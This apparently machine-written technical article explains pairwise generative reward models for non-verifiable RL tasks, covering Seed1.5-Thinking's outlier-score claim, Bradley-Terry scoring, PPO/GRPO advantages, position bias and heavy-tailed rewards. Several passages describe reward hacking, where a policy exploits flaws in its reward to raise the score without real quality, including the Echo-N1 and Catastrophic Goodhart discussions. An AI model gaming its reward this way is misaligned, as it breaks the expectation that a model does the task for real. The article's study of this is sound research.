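# Pairwise generative reward models for tasks without a verifier, and their effect on outlier scores

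## Scores, comparisons and verifiers in reinforcement learning

A pairwise generative reward model is a language model that reads two responses to the same request together and gives the probability that one is better than the other. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a language model tries out responses and receives a score for each. Developers use pairwise generative reward models as judges at this stage for creative writing, summarisation and other tasks where no program can check whether an answer is right. The more common judge for these tasks is a scalar reward model, which reads one response and returns one number with no upper or lower limit.

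*Seed1.5-Thinking*, a technical report published by ByteDance's Seed team in April 2025, states that a pairwise generative reward model made training more stable. The report describes a model of the same name that reasons at length before it answers. It suggests that pairwise judging may help by producing fewer outlier scores, which are rewards far outside the range of the others. Whether this explanation holds depends on how rewards affect a model during training.

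### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution that its weights determine, so the same prompt can yield many different responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the training loop that builds on this variation. The model under training, called the policy, generates responses to a batch of prompts, and a judge scores each response. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's weights according to the scores, and the adjusted policy generates the next batch, often over thousands of rounds.

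The score is the reward, and the policy gets nothing else: nobody shows it a better response to imitate. In simplified form, the change in the weights is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives to that response. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make $y$ more likely. The factor $A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the response scored than expected. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. For the same gradient, a response with an advantage of 10 contributes ten times as much to the weight update as a response with an advantage of 1.

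Suppose every response to an easy prompt earns a reward between 7 and 9. The raw rewards would push up the probability of every response the policy sampled, even the weak ones. If the algorithm first subtracts an expected reward of 8, only responses that score above 8 become more likely, and those below 8 become less likely. Lambert explains that such a baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average direction, provided that it does not depend on the response being judged.

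### What a verifier can settle

For some tasks the reward comes from a verifier, a program or model that checks a response against a known answer or a test. A maths problem with the answer 524288 is the plain case. The policy may reason in any way it likes, and the verifier looks only at whether the final answer matches. The usual reward, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), is 1 if the response is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

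The verifiable part of ByteDance's training set held about 100,000 problems in mathematics and science, programming tasks with unit tests, and about 10,000 logic puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. The team used language models as verifiers for the maths and science problems, since a correct answer can take several forms. The first, Seed-Verifier, reads the question, the known answer and the policy's answer, and returns "YES" if the two answers mean the same. It was not fully reliable. Given $2^{19}$ and 524288, it might return "YES" one time and "NO" another. A second version, which reasons step by step before it decides, agreed with human labels on 99.3% of 456 test cases, against 82.7% for the first. The team had picked those cases because the first verifier gave unstable results on them, so 82.7% understates its general accuracy. Even when a verifier is wrong, the question has a correct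 answer and the verdict takes one of two values.

Writing a story is a non-verifiable task because no reference answer or test decides whether the story is good. A program can count the words, or check that a lighthouse appears if the prompt asked for one, but it cannot determine whether the ending works. Two stories written to the same prompt may succeed in quite different ways, and a third that resembles neither may be better than both. *Seed1.5-Thinking* classes creative writing, translation, role-playing and general-knowledge questions as non-verifiable.

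A summary falls between the maths answer and the story. Its faithfulness can be checked, at least in principle, by asking whether the source supports each statement, and a wrong year is an error whatever the reader's taste. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) prints a model-written summary that contains such errors. But two faithful summaries can leave out different things, and checking them against the source does not settle which omission is worse, how much detail to keep, or how well the text reads. A faithfulness check can therefore reject unfaithful summaries, but it cannot rank the faithful ones. A policy rewarded only for faithfulness could score well by copying the first sentence of every article.

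### How comparisons become a score

Developers rely on human judgement for tasks that a verifier cannot check, and they mostly collect it as comparisons. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one.

In an early and influential example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) collected summaries of Reddit posts from several sources, including the current policy and human-written references, and asked evaluators to pick the better of two. They trained a reward model on these choices and used its output as the reward for the policy. According to the 2022 survey, human judges preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time.

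The step from choices to a number rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the two strengths. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the assumption reads

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

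The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 point gives about 73%, 2 points about 88%, and 3 points about 95%.

To build the scorer, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a single number. They then train it on pairs in which a person chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, with the loss

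$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the rejected response 2 points higher instead, the loss is about 2.13. Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons, which raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones until the gaps in score fit how often people chose one response over the other.

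The resulting model is trained on pairs, but during reinforcement learning it reads one response at a time and returns a score $r(x, y)$. Lambert notes, as do Liu and colleagues, that the data determine only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves each predicted preference unchanged. Because people compare responses to the same prompt, the added number could even differ between prompts without changing the loss. A score of 4 on a request for a poem therefore need not mean the same thing as a 4 on a request for a summary. The formula also sets no highest or lowest score.

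A comparison also records which answer a person preferred, but not why. In one example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on language models, two models are asked who the president of South Africa is. One answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the reader to check a recent source, and the human judge preferred it. The label does not show whether the judge cared about the name, the advice or the fuller sentence. The reward model has to infer this from thousands of other pairs, and it can get it wrong.

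A policy trained to maximize an imperfect score tends to exploit its flaws, which raises the reward without raising the quality the reward should measure. This is called reward hacking. The standard precaution is to subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy made before reinforcement learning began. The penalty limits how far the policy drifts but does not change the scores themselves.

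### The advantage in PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms account for most of the work discussed here, and they differ chiefly in where the expected score comes from.

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, trains a second network alongside the policy. This value model, also known as the critic, predicts at every token how much reward the response will earn in the end. In its simplest form the advantage at token $t$ is the reward actually obtained minus the prediction, $A_t = R - V_t$. Lambert illustrates this with a response that earns 0.73. The value model predicts 0.45 early in the response, then 0.55, 0.62, 0.68 and 0.71, and finally 0.73. The advantages are accordingly 0.28, 0.18, 0.11, 0.05, 0.02 and 0, so the early tokens, where the outcome was still better than predicted, get most of the credit. Practical systems generally use a smoothed version, generalised advantage estimation:

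$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Each $\delta_t$ is the surprise at one token, calculated as the reward received there plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction. The discount $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the sum gives to later surprises. At $\lambda = 1$, the formula reduces to reward minus prediction.

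PPO also restrains the size of each update. It maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the token divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. Once that ratio has moved past the limit in the desired direction, the token stops contributing to the update. The clip applies to the ratio and leaves the advantage alone. An extreme reward thus enters the first step on a batch at full strength, before any ratio has moved.

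Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced, does away with the value model. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, and the group supplies the expectation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the advantage of response $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and every token in the response receives this same value. Take four answers to a maths problem, one of them right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Now take four stories that a scalar reward model scores at 2.1, 1.9, 1.5 and 0.9. Their advantages are 1.09, 0.65, −0.22 and −1.53. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the policy nothing;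 implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as in *OR Else* (2026), to avoid a division by zero.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so adding 5 to every reward in a group, or doubling all of them, doesn't change the advantages. This matters for scores without a fixed scale. Under PPO, the value model can learn to predict the extra 5, but doubling the spread of the rewards roughly doubles the advantages unless the developers rescale the rewards first. *Seed1.5-Thinking* describes a PPO-type recipe that uses a value model trained in advance and generalised advantage estimation, and it doesn't list reward rescaling among its techniques.

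### The Seed1.5-Thinking claim

ByteDance's team trained one policy on verifiable and non-verifiable tasks in the same run, which is mixed training. Verifiers scored some of the data, a reward model scored the rest, and for a further class of data the team combined both scores. (It treated interference between domains as a separate difficulty and adjusted the mix of prompts during training to reduce it.)

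The reward model used the same human preference data as Doubao 1.5 Pro, an earlier ByteDance model. These data consist mainly of creative writing and summarisation. The reward model followed the pairwise design of Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, in which a judge answers yes or no to whether one response is better than another. The reward is the probability of "YES" or "NO", which expresses a degree of preference. Seed-Verifier also outputs "YES" or "NO", but as a verdict on whether two answers are equivalent.

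*Seed1.5-Thinking* says that experimental results demonstrate that its pairwise generative reward model makes reinforcement learning more stable, particularly in mixed training, because it minimises conflicts between the two types of reward. The paper links this improvement to outlier scores more tentatively, saying that it "may be attributed to" the pairwise model's advantage over conventional reward models in mitigating such scores, which avoids large discrepancies between its score distribution and the verifier's.

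That proposal holds only if conventional reward models produce outliers often enough to matter and the pairwise model produces fewer. Having fewer outliers must also bring its scores closer to the verifier's, and this closeness must be what steadied the training. In the same passage, the team also says that direct comparison keeps the judge from dwelling on irrelevant details, which suggests another possible explanation. The pairwise model may have judged better, and that might have steadied the training even with the same number of outliers.

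The report doesn't let a reader tell these apart. For this claim, it includes no training curve, no ablation (a run with one component removed or exchanged) and no histogram of scores from either kind of reward model. It does not define stability or say how far from the rest a score must lie to count as an outlier. Its ablations instead test the model from which reinforcement learning starts and the choice of training algorithm, and both use scores on a mathematics competition. The lack of a curve matters because the team says that two runs can sometimes differ by as much as 10 points. A single steady run with the pairwise model and a single unsteady run without it would not be strong evidence.

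The Seed report also does not specify what the policy's response is compared against. A win probability means little without this information, since the other response could be a human-written text, an older model's output or another sample from the same policy. Xu and colleagues compare against what they call a ground-truth anchor, but the Seed report cites their method without specifying whether it uses the same kind of comparison. The company's announcement four days later, ByteDance Seed's *ByteDance's Latest Thinking Model, Seed-Thinking-v1.5 Technical Details Disclosed* (2025), mentions a "dual-track" reward system and tens of millions of "AB tests", but it adds no measurement of stability and does not identify the comparison response either.

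One result in *Seed1.5-Thinking* concerns tasks without a verifier. Expert evaluators held conversations of several rounds with Seed1.5-Thinking and with DeepSeek R1, a rival reasoning model, on subjects from creative writing to the humanities. They scored each round from 0 to 4 and recorded a win or a loss for the whole session. The report gives an overall win ratio of 8.0% in favour of Seed1.5-Thinking, which it elsewhere describes as surpassing R1 by 8% in win rate, so the figure is presumably a margin and not the share of sessions won. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model, because the two models also differ in their pretraining, fine-tuning data, prompts and algorithms, any of which could have produced the margin. Isolating it would require comparing Seed1.5-Thinking with an otherwise identical model trained with a scalar reward model, and the team reports no such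 comparison.

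## How a pairwise generative reward model is trained and read

The judge in Pairwise-RL, the method of Xu and colleagues that the Seed1.5-Thinking team followed, answers with one word. Other developers have since trained judges that write out their reasoning before they choose, and these judges convert a comparison into a reward differently.

### One question, one word

Xu and colleagues start from a pretrained language model and phrase the comparison as ordinary text. The prompt contains the request $q$, the two responses and an optional rule $R$, which they usually leave empty. It ends with a question, "is the response y* better than y? Answer yes or no", and a blank for the answer. During reinforcement learning, $y$ is the policy's response and $y^*$ is the reference response, the text against which the judge compares it. (Elsewhere in the paper they describe the question as asking whether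 $y$ beats $y^*$. The discrepancy is harmless, because the judge sees every pair both ways round.)

A language model already has an output layer, the language-model head, which gives each token in the vocabulary a number called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Pairwise-RL keeps the head and reads only two of its entries. As long as other words get next to no probability,

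$$p(\text{yes}) \approx \sigma(\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}})$$

where $\ell$ stands for a logit. Logits of 3.1 for "yes" and 1.7 for "no" therefore give a probability of 0.80. The new layer that replaces the head in a scalar reward model starts with no training at all. Xu and colleagues regard this as a mismatch between what pretraining taught the model and what the reward model has to do. They expect the yes-or-no format to preserve more of the model's existing grasp of language.

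The training data are 261,760 pairs of responses that people had compared. Each pair has a correct word, and the loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to that word. A probability of 0.8 on the correct word gives a loss of 0.22, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.1 gives 2.30. This loss is close to the Bradley-Terry loss of a scalar reward model. Both take the negative logarithm of a sigmoid, but a scalar model applies the sigmoid to the difference between two separately computed scores, while Pairwise-RL applies it to a gap between logits that the judge computes from both responses together.

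Pretrained weights bring a complication called position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer a response because of where it stands in the prompt. Xu and colleagues counter it in two ways. They put each pair into the same training batch twice, once in each order, so that a judge that always favours the first response gets one of the two wrong. They also add a penalty for inconsistency. Let $p_1$ be the probability of "yes" when the prompt asks whether $y$ is better than $y^*$, and $p_2$ the probability of "no" when it asks whether $y^*$ is better than $y$. Both numbers estimate the chance that $y$ is better, so a judge without position bias would make them equal. For a pair in which people preferred $y$, the loss comes to

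$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\log p_1 + \log p_2\big) + \zeta\,(p_1 - p_2)^2, \qquad \zeta = 0.1$$

The penalty is small. With $p_1 = 0.8$ and $p_2 = 0.7$, the cross-entropy part is 0.29 and the penalty adds 0.001. Even for a badly biased judge, with $p_1 = 0.95$ and $p_2 = 0.30$, the penalty adds only 0.04 to a cross-entropy of 0.63. Training on both orders therefore pushes the judge towards consistency more than the penalty does. Xu and colleagues say they kept the penalty's weight small to preserve some difference between the positions.

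### From two answers to one reward

When the judge is ready, it scores the policy's response by answering the question in both orders. The reward is the average:

$$r(y \mid y^*, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_1 + p_2)$$

Suppose the policy has written a story. The judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 when asked whether the story is better than the reference, and "no" a probability of 0.7 when asked whether the reference is better than the story. The story's reward is the average of the two, 0.75.

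If the two responses are identical, so are the two prompts, and the judge must give the same answer to both. If it answers "yes" with probability 0.6, then $p_1$ is 0.6, $p_2$ is 0.4, and the reward is 0.5. The reward would also be 0.5 if the judge answered "yes" with probability 0.9. Xu and colleagues present this as one of two benefits of averaging, the other being that two estimates together are less noisy than one.

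Averaging has a limit that their example of identical responses does not bring out. Suppose that a judge without position bias would see a log-odds of $d$ in favour of the policy's response, and that position bias adds a constant $b$ for whichever response comes first. The reward becomes

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sigma(d+b) + \sigma(d-b)\big)$$

At $d = 0$ the averaged reward is 0.5 whatever the bias. At any other value of $d$, a larger bias pulls the reward closer to 0.5. If the unbiased probability is 0.80 and the bias is 2, the judge returns 0.97 in one order and 0.35 in the other, and the average is 0.66. Averaging stops position bias from favouring either response, but the bias still weakens the signal. A narrow range of rewards from a pairwise judge can therefore come from position bias or from careful judgement.

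Xu and colleagues measured how often their judge agreed with human choices when the two responses were shown in each order. Order made almost no difference on data that resembled the training set, where agreement was 68.3% and 68.4%. On unfamiliar prompts, agreement was 74.4% in one order and 70.5% in the other. Averaging over both orders raised agreement to 69.5% on the familiar data but only matched the better order on the unfamiliar prompts, although the paper describes averaging as a consistent improvement over both.

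### How much the order matters elsewhere

Position bias varies greatly between models. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a test in which judges pick the correct one of two formal mathematical proofs, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.0% of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model built for theorem proving, dropped from 94.9% to 9.8%, so it picked the first proof almost regardless of content. GPT-4o leaned towards the second proof. A judge that reads one response at a time cannot have this bias.

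The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality. Such pairs are common in reinforcement learning if the reference response comes from the policy itself or from the model it was initialized from.

Developers can reduce position bias while training the judge. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) reports that two judges became steadily more consistent as they trained on more data, and that the one that started from the weaker model improved more. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) addresses the bias more directly with reinforcement learning. The judge's reward rises by 1 when its verdicts in the two orders agree and falls by 1 when they differ. *ConsistRM* (2026), which trains judges partly on the consistency of their own output,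 reports increases of 1.4 to 5.3 in a score for agreement between orders.

A model can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another model tested in *FormalRewardBench*, gave the same answer in both orders 98.4% of the time but had an accuracy of 0%, because it consistently chose the wrong proof. A consistency term is therefore useful only alongside a correctness term. The permutation-aware method includes a correctness term of 1 or −1, and Pairwise-RL uses cross-entropy for the same purpose.

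The alternative is to leave the judge as it is and correct for the bias when reading its verdicts. Pairwise-RL judges every pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities. The method in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also uses both orders, but it drops responses that end in a tie from the policy update. Dropping a response removes its effect on the policy, whereas a reward of 0.5 still enters the advantage calculation and can push the response up or down depending on what the other responses earned.

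### A judge that writes its own criteria

Unlike the Pairwise-RL judge, the one that Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba trained in *Writing-Zero* (2025) gives reasons. They built it from Qwen3-32B-Base, a pretrained model not yet trained to follow instructions, and intended it mainly for creative writing in Chinese. The judge reads a request and two responses, writes principles for judging responses to that particular request, critiques both responses against those principles, and gives each a score between 0 and 10, which can include decimals.

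The prompt supplies four general criteria: following instructions, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness. The judge adds its own criteria, assigns all of them weights that sum to 100%, and computes a weighted average for each response. None of the four general criteria concerns style, structure or imagination, so how well a story is written affects the score only through the criteria the judge adds. The judge adds these after reading both responses, so it could choose criteria that happen to suit one of them. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) avoids this by having one model write the criteria from the request alone and a second model apply them to the two responses.

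Jia and colleagues had about 200,000 human comparisons, of which 30,000 concerned writing. They trained a scalar reward model on the full set, used it to rescore the writing pairs, and kept roughly 10,000 in which the preferred response scored high and well above the other. The pairwise judge learned from these pairs, so its training data probably included few cases where the scalar model's scores contradicted the human label or were close together.

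The base model could not yet produce a usable critique, so training began with a cold start on a small set of worked examples. The team took 1,000 of the filtered pairs, presented each in both orders, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write principles, critiques and scores for all 2,000 prompts. Claude scored the first response higher about 60% of the time. The team kept a pair only if Claude agreed with the human label in both orders, which left 500 pairs, or 1,000 examples. Random verdicts would have left about 250 pairs, which gives an idea of how hard the pairs were even after filtering.

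Reinforcement learning with GRPO followed. The judge wrote several critiques for each pair, and each critique received a format reward and an accuracy reward. The format reward is 1 if both scores lie between 0 and 10 and −1 otherwise. The accuracy reward depends on the lead $g$, the score of the response that people chose minus the score of the one they rejected. It is −1 if $g$ is negative, 0 if the scores tie, and $\min(g/2,\ 1)$ if $g$ is positive, so it stops growing once the lead reaches 2 points.

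Scores of 7.5 and 7.0 in the right order earn the judge 0.25, and scores of 8 and 6 earn the full 1. Jia and colleagues introduced this 2-point margin to make the judge more sensitive to small differences between responses. However, a correct verdict earns more when the gap is wide, while an incorrect one loses 1 whatever the gap. A judge that is only slightly more confident in one response therefore does best by scoring the two at least 2 points apart, so the gap doesn't measure confidence the way a win probability can. The gap doesn't affect the policy's reward in *Writing-Zero*, which is 1 or −1 depending only on which response scored higher.

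The team also corrected for position bias during this stage by scaling the advantages of correct verdicts so that those against the judge's current leaning count for more. In a batch of 100 verdicts, with 60 for the first response and 40 for the second, the method multiplies the advantage of a correct verdict by 40/50, or 0.8, if it favored the first response and by 60/50, or 1.2, if it favored the second. After the cold start, the judge had leaned towards the second response, the opposite of Claude's habit, even though the examples were perfectly balanced. Reinforcement learning brought the share of verdicts for the first response close to 50% even without the adjustment, but the adjustment made that share fluctuate less from batch to batch.

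Jia and colleagues had to stop training the judge early because generating enough useful examples became too slow. GRPO gains nothing from a pair on which all the sampled verdicts are right or all are wrong, so they discarded such pairs and drew new ones. Late in training they were discarding more than 95%. The original filter favoured clear-cut pairs, which may have contributed to this. Accuracy on the test set had not levelled off when they stopped, and they think the judge they then used to train their policy was probably suboptimal.

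### Confidence scores and a check on the reasoning

StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a 196-billion-parameter language model of the same name, describes a third design. Its judge also reasons first, and compares the policy's response with a fixed reference. It then outputs a confidence score for the chance that the policy's response wins, which StepFun converts into a Bradley-Terry win rate and uses as the reward. StepFun first fine-tuned the judge on judging prompts, then trained it on pairs of responses with a log-sigmoid loss like that of a scalar reward model.

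StepFun subtracts a penalty from a long response's confidence score before converting the score to a win rate. It gives no formula for the conversion, but if it is a sigmoid, as the Bradley-Terry model suggests, the penalty would lower the win rate most when the comparison is close and very little when the response is far ahead. For example, a penalty of 0.5 would lower the win rate from 0.80 to 0.71 for a response with a score of 1.4, but only from 0.98 to 0.97 for a response with a score of 4. StepFun reports that the penalty effectively limited growth in response length during training. Responses with invented citations, overconfident claims or a mix of languages get a reward of zero, the same as a certain defeat.

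A judge that reasons before giving a verdict can reach the right verdict through wrong reasoning. There are only two possible verdicts, so a guess is correct half the time, and rewarding the verdict alone reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) documents this inconsistency in current pairwise judges. StepFun's remedy is a second model, MetaRM, which examines the judge's reasoning during training and lowers the reward when a correct verdict rests on flawed reasoning.

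In a 200-step reinforcement learning test on an internal model, the judge with MetaRM outperformed the judge without it by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark. The consistency is encouraging, but StepFun reports the result in one sentence and doesn't mention repeated runs, and a difference of 0.5% could easily be chance.

StepFun used a similar judge for a smaller model that also processes images. According to the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), the judge compares a response with one from a more capable teacher model. It reasons explicitly and then derives a "fine-grained scalar score", which is meant to distinguish between responses that both look plausible.

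### Four ingredients in one name

Replacing a scalar reward model with a pairwise generative one changes four things at once: the new model reads both responses together, scores the policy's response relative to a reference, expresses its judgment through the language-model head, and produces a bounded output. These changes usually occur together, but each can occur without some of the others, and an improvement after the switch could be due to any of them.

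A scalar reward model can also use a reference response and give a bounded reward, but it scores the two responses separately and has no language-model head. The Bradley-Terry sigmoid turns the difference between the scores into a win probability. The subtraction removes any offset that differs between prompts, and the sigmoid keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues compare this calculation with the one for their own judge. If the scalar reward model gives the policy's response 4.2 and the reference 2.8, the difference is 1.4 and the reward is 0.80, the same as the Pairwise-RL judge would return for a gap of 1.4 between "yes" and "no".

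This combination has been tried at least once. *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on reinforcement learning for empathetic conversation, trained a policy twice with the scalar reward model WorldPM. The first run used WorldPM's raw score as the reward, and the second used WorldPM's estimate of the probability that the policy's response was better than a fixed, high-quality reference. Reward hacking began after about 3,000 samples with the raw score and about 4,000 with the probability. The delay is modest, and because the second run introduced the reference and the limits together, the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. Joint reading played no part in the delay, since a scalar model scores each response separately.

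A generative reward model does not have to be pairwise. *Think-RM* (2025) defines the term to include models that read a single response and write down a score for it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) used the same kind of language-model judge on single responses, pairs and groups of three. On hard prompts, policies improved as the judge compared more responses at once. On the other prompts, the gains mostly levelled off at pairs. Comparing every response with every other takes a lot of compute, since 8 responses make 28 pairs and 16 make 120.

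A language-model head does not guarantee a bounded reward either. *Reward Auditor* (2025) defines a pairwise judge's score as the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the verdict "A" or "B". A probability of 0.75 becomes −0.29, but 0.001 becomes −6.9, and the score has no lower bound. If two developers used the same judge with the same verdicts, but one used the probability as the reward and the other used its logarithm, only the second could get an extreme negative reward.

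| Judge | Reads both responses together | Scores relative to a reference | Uses the language-model head | Has upper and lower limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model, raw score | no | no | no | no |
| Scalar reward model with reference and sigmoid, as in *Echo-N1* | no | yes | no | yes |
| Language model that scores one response out of 10 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Pairwise judge read by log-probability, as in *Reward Auditor* | yes | yes | yes | upper only |
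| Pairwise-RL judge | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Joint reading is the one feature of a pairwise model that a scalar reward model cannot reproduce. A scalar model scores each response separately, so its scores imply a single ranking. If response A leads B by 1 point and B leads C by 1 point, A must lead C by 2 points, which means a win probability of 88%. A judge that reads A and C together can give a different probability. It can also detect that two summaries give different years for the same event and check which year is in the source. Because its judgments are not bound to a single ranking, they can also be inconsistent, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

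Xu and colleagues offer some evidence that judging two responses together captures information that separate scores lose. They trained a scalar reward model so that the difference between its scores for two responses would match their pairwise judge's win probability, then used it to train a value model. The resulting policy did worse than one whose value model took the reference response directly as input. They attribute this to the scalar model's inaccuracy in matching the judge, because the judge takes both responses as input at once and the scalar model does not. A simpler reason may be that their training objective, as printed, equates a win probability with a plain difference in scores, without a sigmoid. For two identical responses, the win probability is 0.5 and the difference is 0, so no scalar reward model could have matched the judge exactly, whether or not judging the responses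 together adds information.

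## What an outlier score is and why comparison limits it

*Seed1.5-Thinking* states that its pairwise judge reduces outlier scores, but "outlier" can mean at least three things, and comparison affects each differently.

An outlier score is far from the other scores on the same prompt. Suppose a scalar reward model gives four stories scores of 1.5, 1.9, 2.1 and 11, and gives the reference response 2.0. Subtracting the reference's score leaves −0.5, −0.1, 0.1 and 9, which the sigmoid turns into win probabilities of 0.38, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.9999. The fourth story is still an outlier, but comparison has shrunk its lead over the next-highest story from almost 9 to about 0.5.

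A reward model can also shift all the scores on a prompt up or down. Four summaries of an article might score between 6 and 8 while four equally good poems score between −3 and −1. No score stands out from the others on its prompt, but the two groups are far apart in the batch. If the reference responses score 7 and −2, subtracting each reference score from the scores on its prompt puts both groups between −1 and 1, which gives win probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73. Comparison removes the shift completely if each reference has the same shift as the other responses to its prompt and the two references are about equally good.

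The word "outlier" can also describe a poor response with a high score. The score may not look unusual. For example, a dull story that scores 2.1 is overrated if a better one scores 1.9. Applying a sigmoid can't correct this because it keeps the responses in the same order. Correcting it requires a judge that ranks the two stories differently.

The Seed team's explanation is about score distributions, so it fits extreme scores and shifted prompts better than overrated responses. It also assumes that scalar reward models produce outlier scores, and their training gives some reason to expect this.

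### Scores without a common level or a ceiling

Bradley-Terry training constrains the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, but it doesn't fix the overall level of scores for each prompt. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compares using one such scale for all prompts to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. A player's rating predicts results against other players of the same game, but a chess rating of 2,000 can't be compared with a poker rating of 2,000. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a developer who needs a calibrated probability has to add a separate calibration step.

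Prompts also differ in how hard their responses are to judge. Sun writes the chance of preferring one response as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{(v_1^2 + v_2^2)/2}}\right)$$

where $v$ stands for the variation in people's judgements of a response. Common practice sets every $v$ to 1, which leaves the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. The scores then have to absorb the variation. If 95% of people prefer one summary because the other has a wrong date, the fitted gap is 2.9 points. If 60% prefer one poem to another, the gap is 0.4. The wider gap shows that people agreed more, and it may or may not mean that the difference in quality was larger. Subtracting a reference score cancels a shift in level, but it leaves this difference in spread.

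Large shifts are not inevitable. A reward model uses the same weights for all prompts, so its score levels for different prompts aren't independent, and training on one prompt also affects its scores on similar ones. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, also question comparing only responses to the same prompt. Their theoretical analysis supports comparisons across prompts, which would give the training data some information about relative levels.

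The other premise is that nothing stops a score from growing. For a pair in which the chosen response leads by $g$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(g)$, and the strength with which training pushes the two scores further apart is

$$-\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dg} = 1 - \sigma(g)$$

This weight is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 at a gap of 2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. It never reaches zero, so a wider gap always lowers the loss a little. Disagreement between people would stop the gap from growing. If three in four prefer the same response, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.1. But as Sun and colleagues point out, a response in a typical preference dataset appears in only one comparison. A large network could keep widening the gap to fit that single label.

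In practice, the push to widen a gap becomes very weak long before the gap reaches 10, and developers often train a reward model for only one pass over the data. The loss therefore allows extreme scores but doesn't make them common. The Pairwise-RL judge's loss works in much the same way, but the judge gives the policy a probability, while an ordinary scalar reward model gives it the score itself.

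### How often extreme scores occur

A rare extreme score can greatly affect a policy that maximises its average reward. The usual safeguard is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probability distribution has moved from its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this penalty in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the reward as true quality plus an error, and ask what happens if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

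The penalty then fails because a rare, high-scoring response can raise the average reward with little KL divergence. Suppose the starting policy writes a response scoring 1,000 once in a million attempts, and everything else it writes scores about 0. A policy that writes that response once in a thousand attempts has an average reward of about 1, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.006. If the response instead scores 10,000 and goes from once in a hundred million attempts to once in ten thousand, the gain is again 1 and the divergence is only 0.0008. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, some policy can reach any average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence. Its responses may be no better than the starting policy's, since almost all of them are the same.

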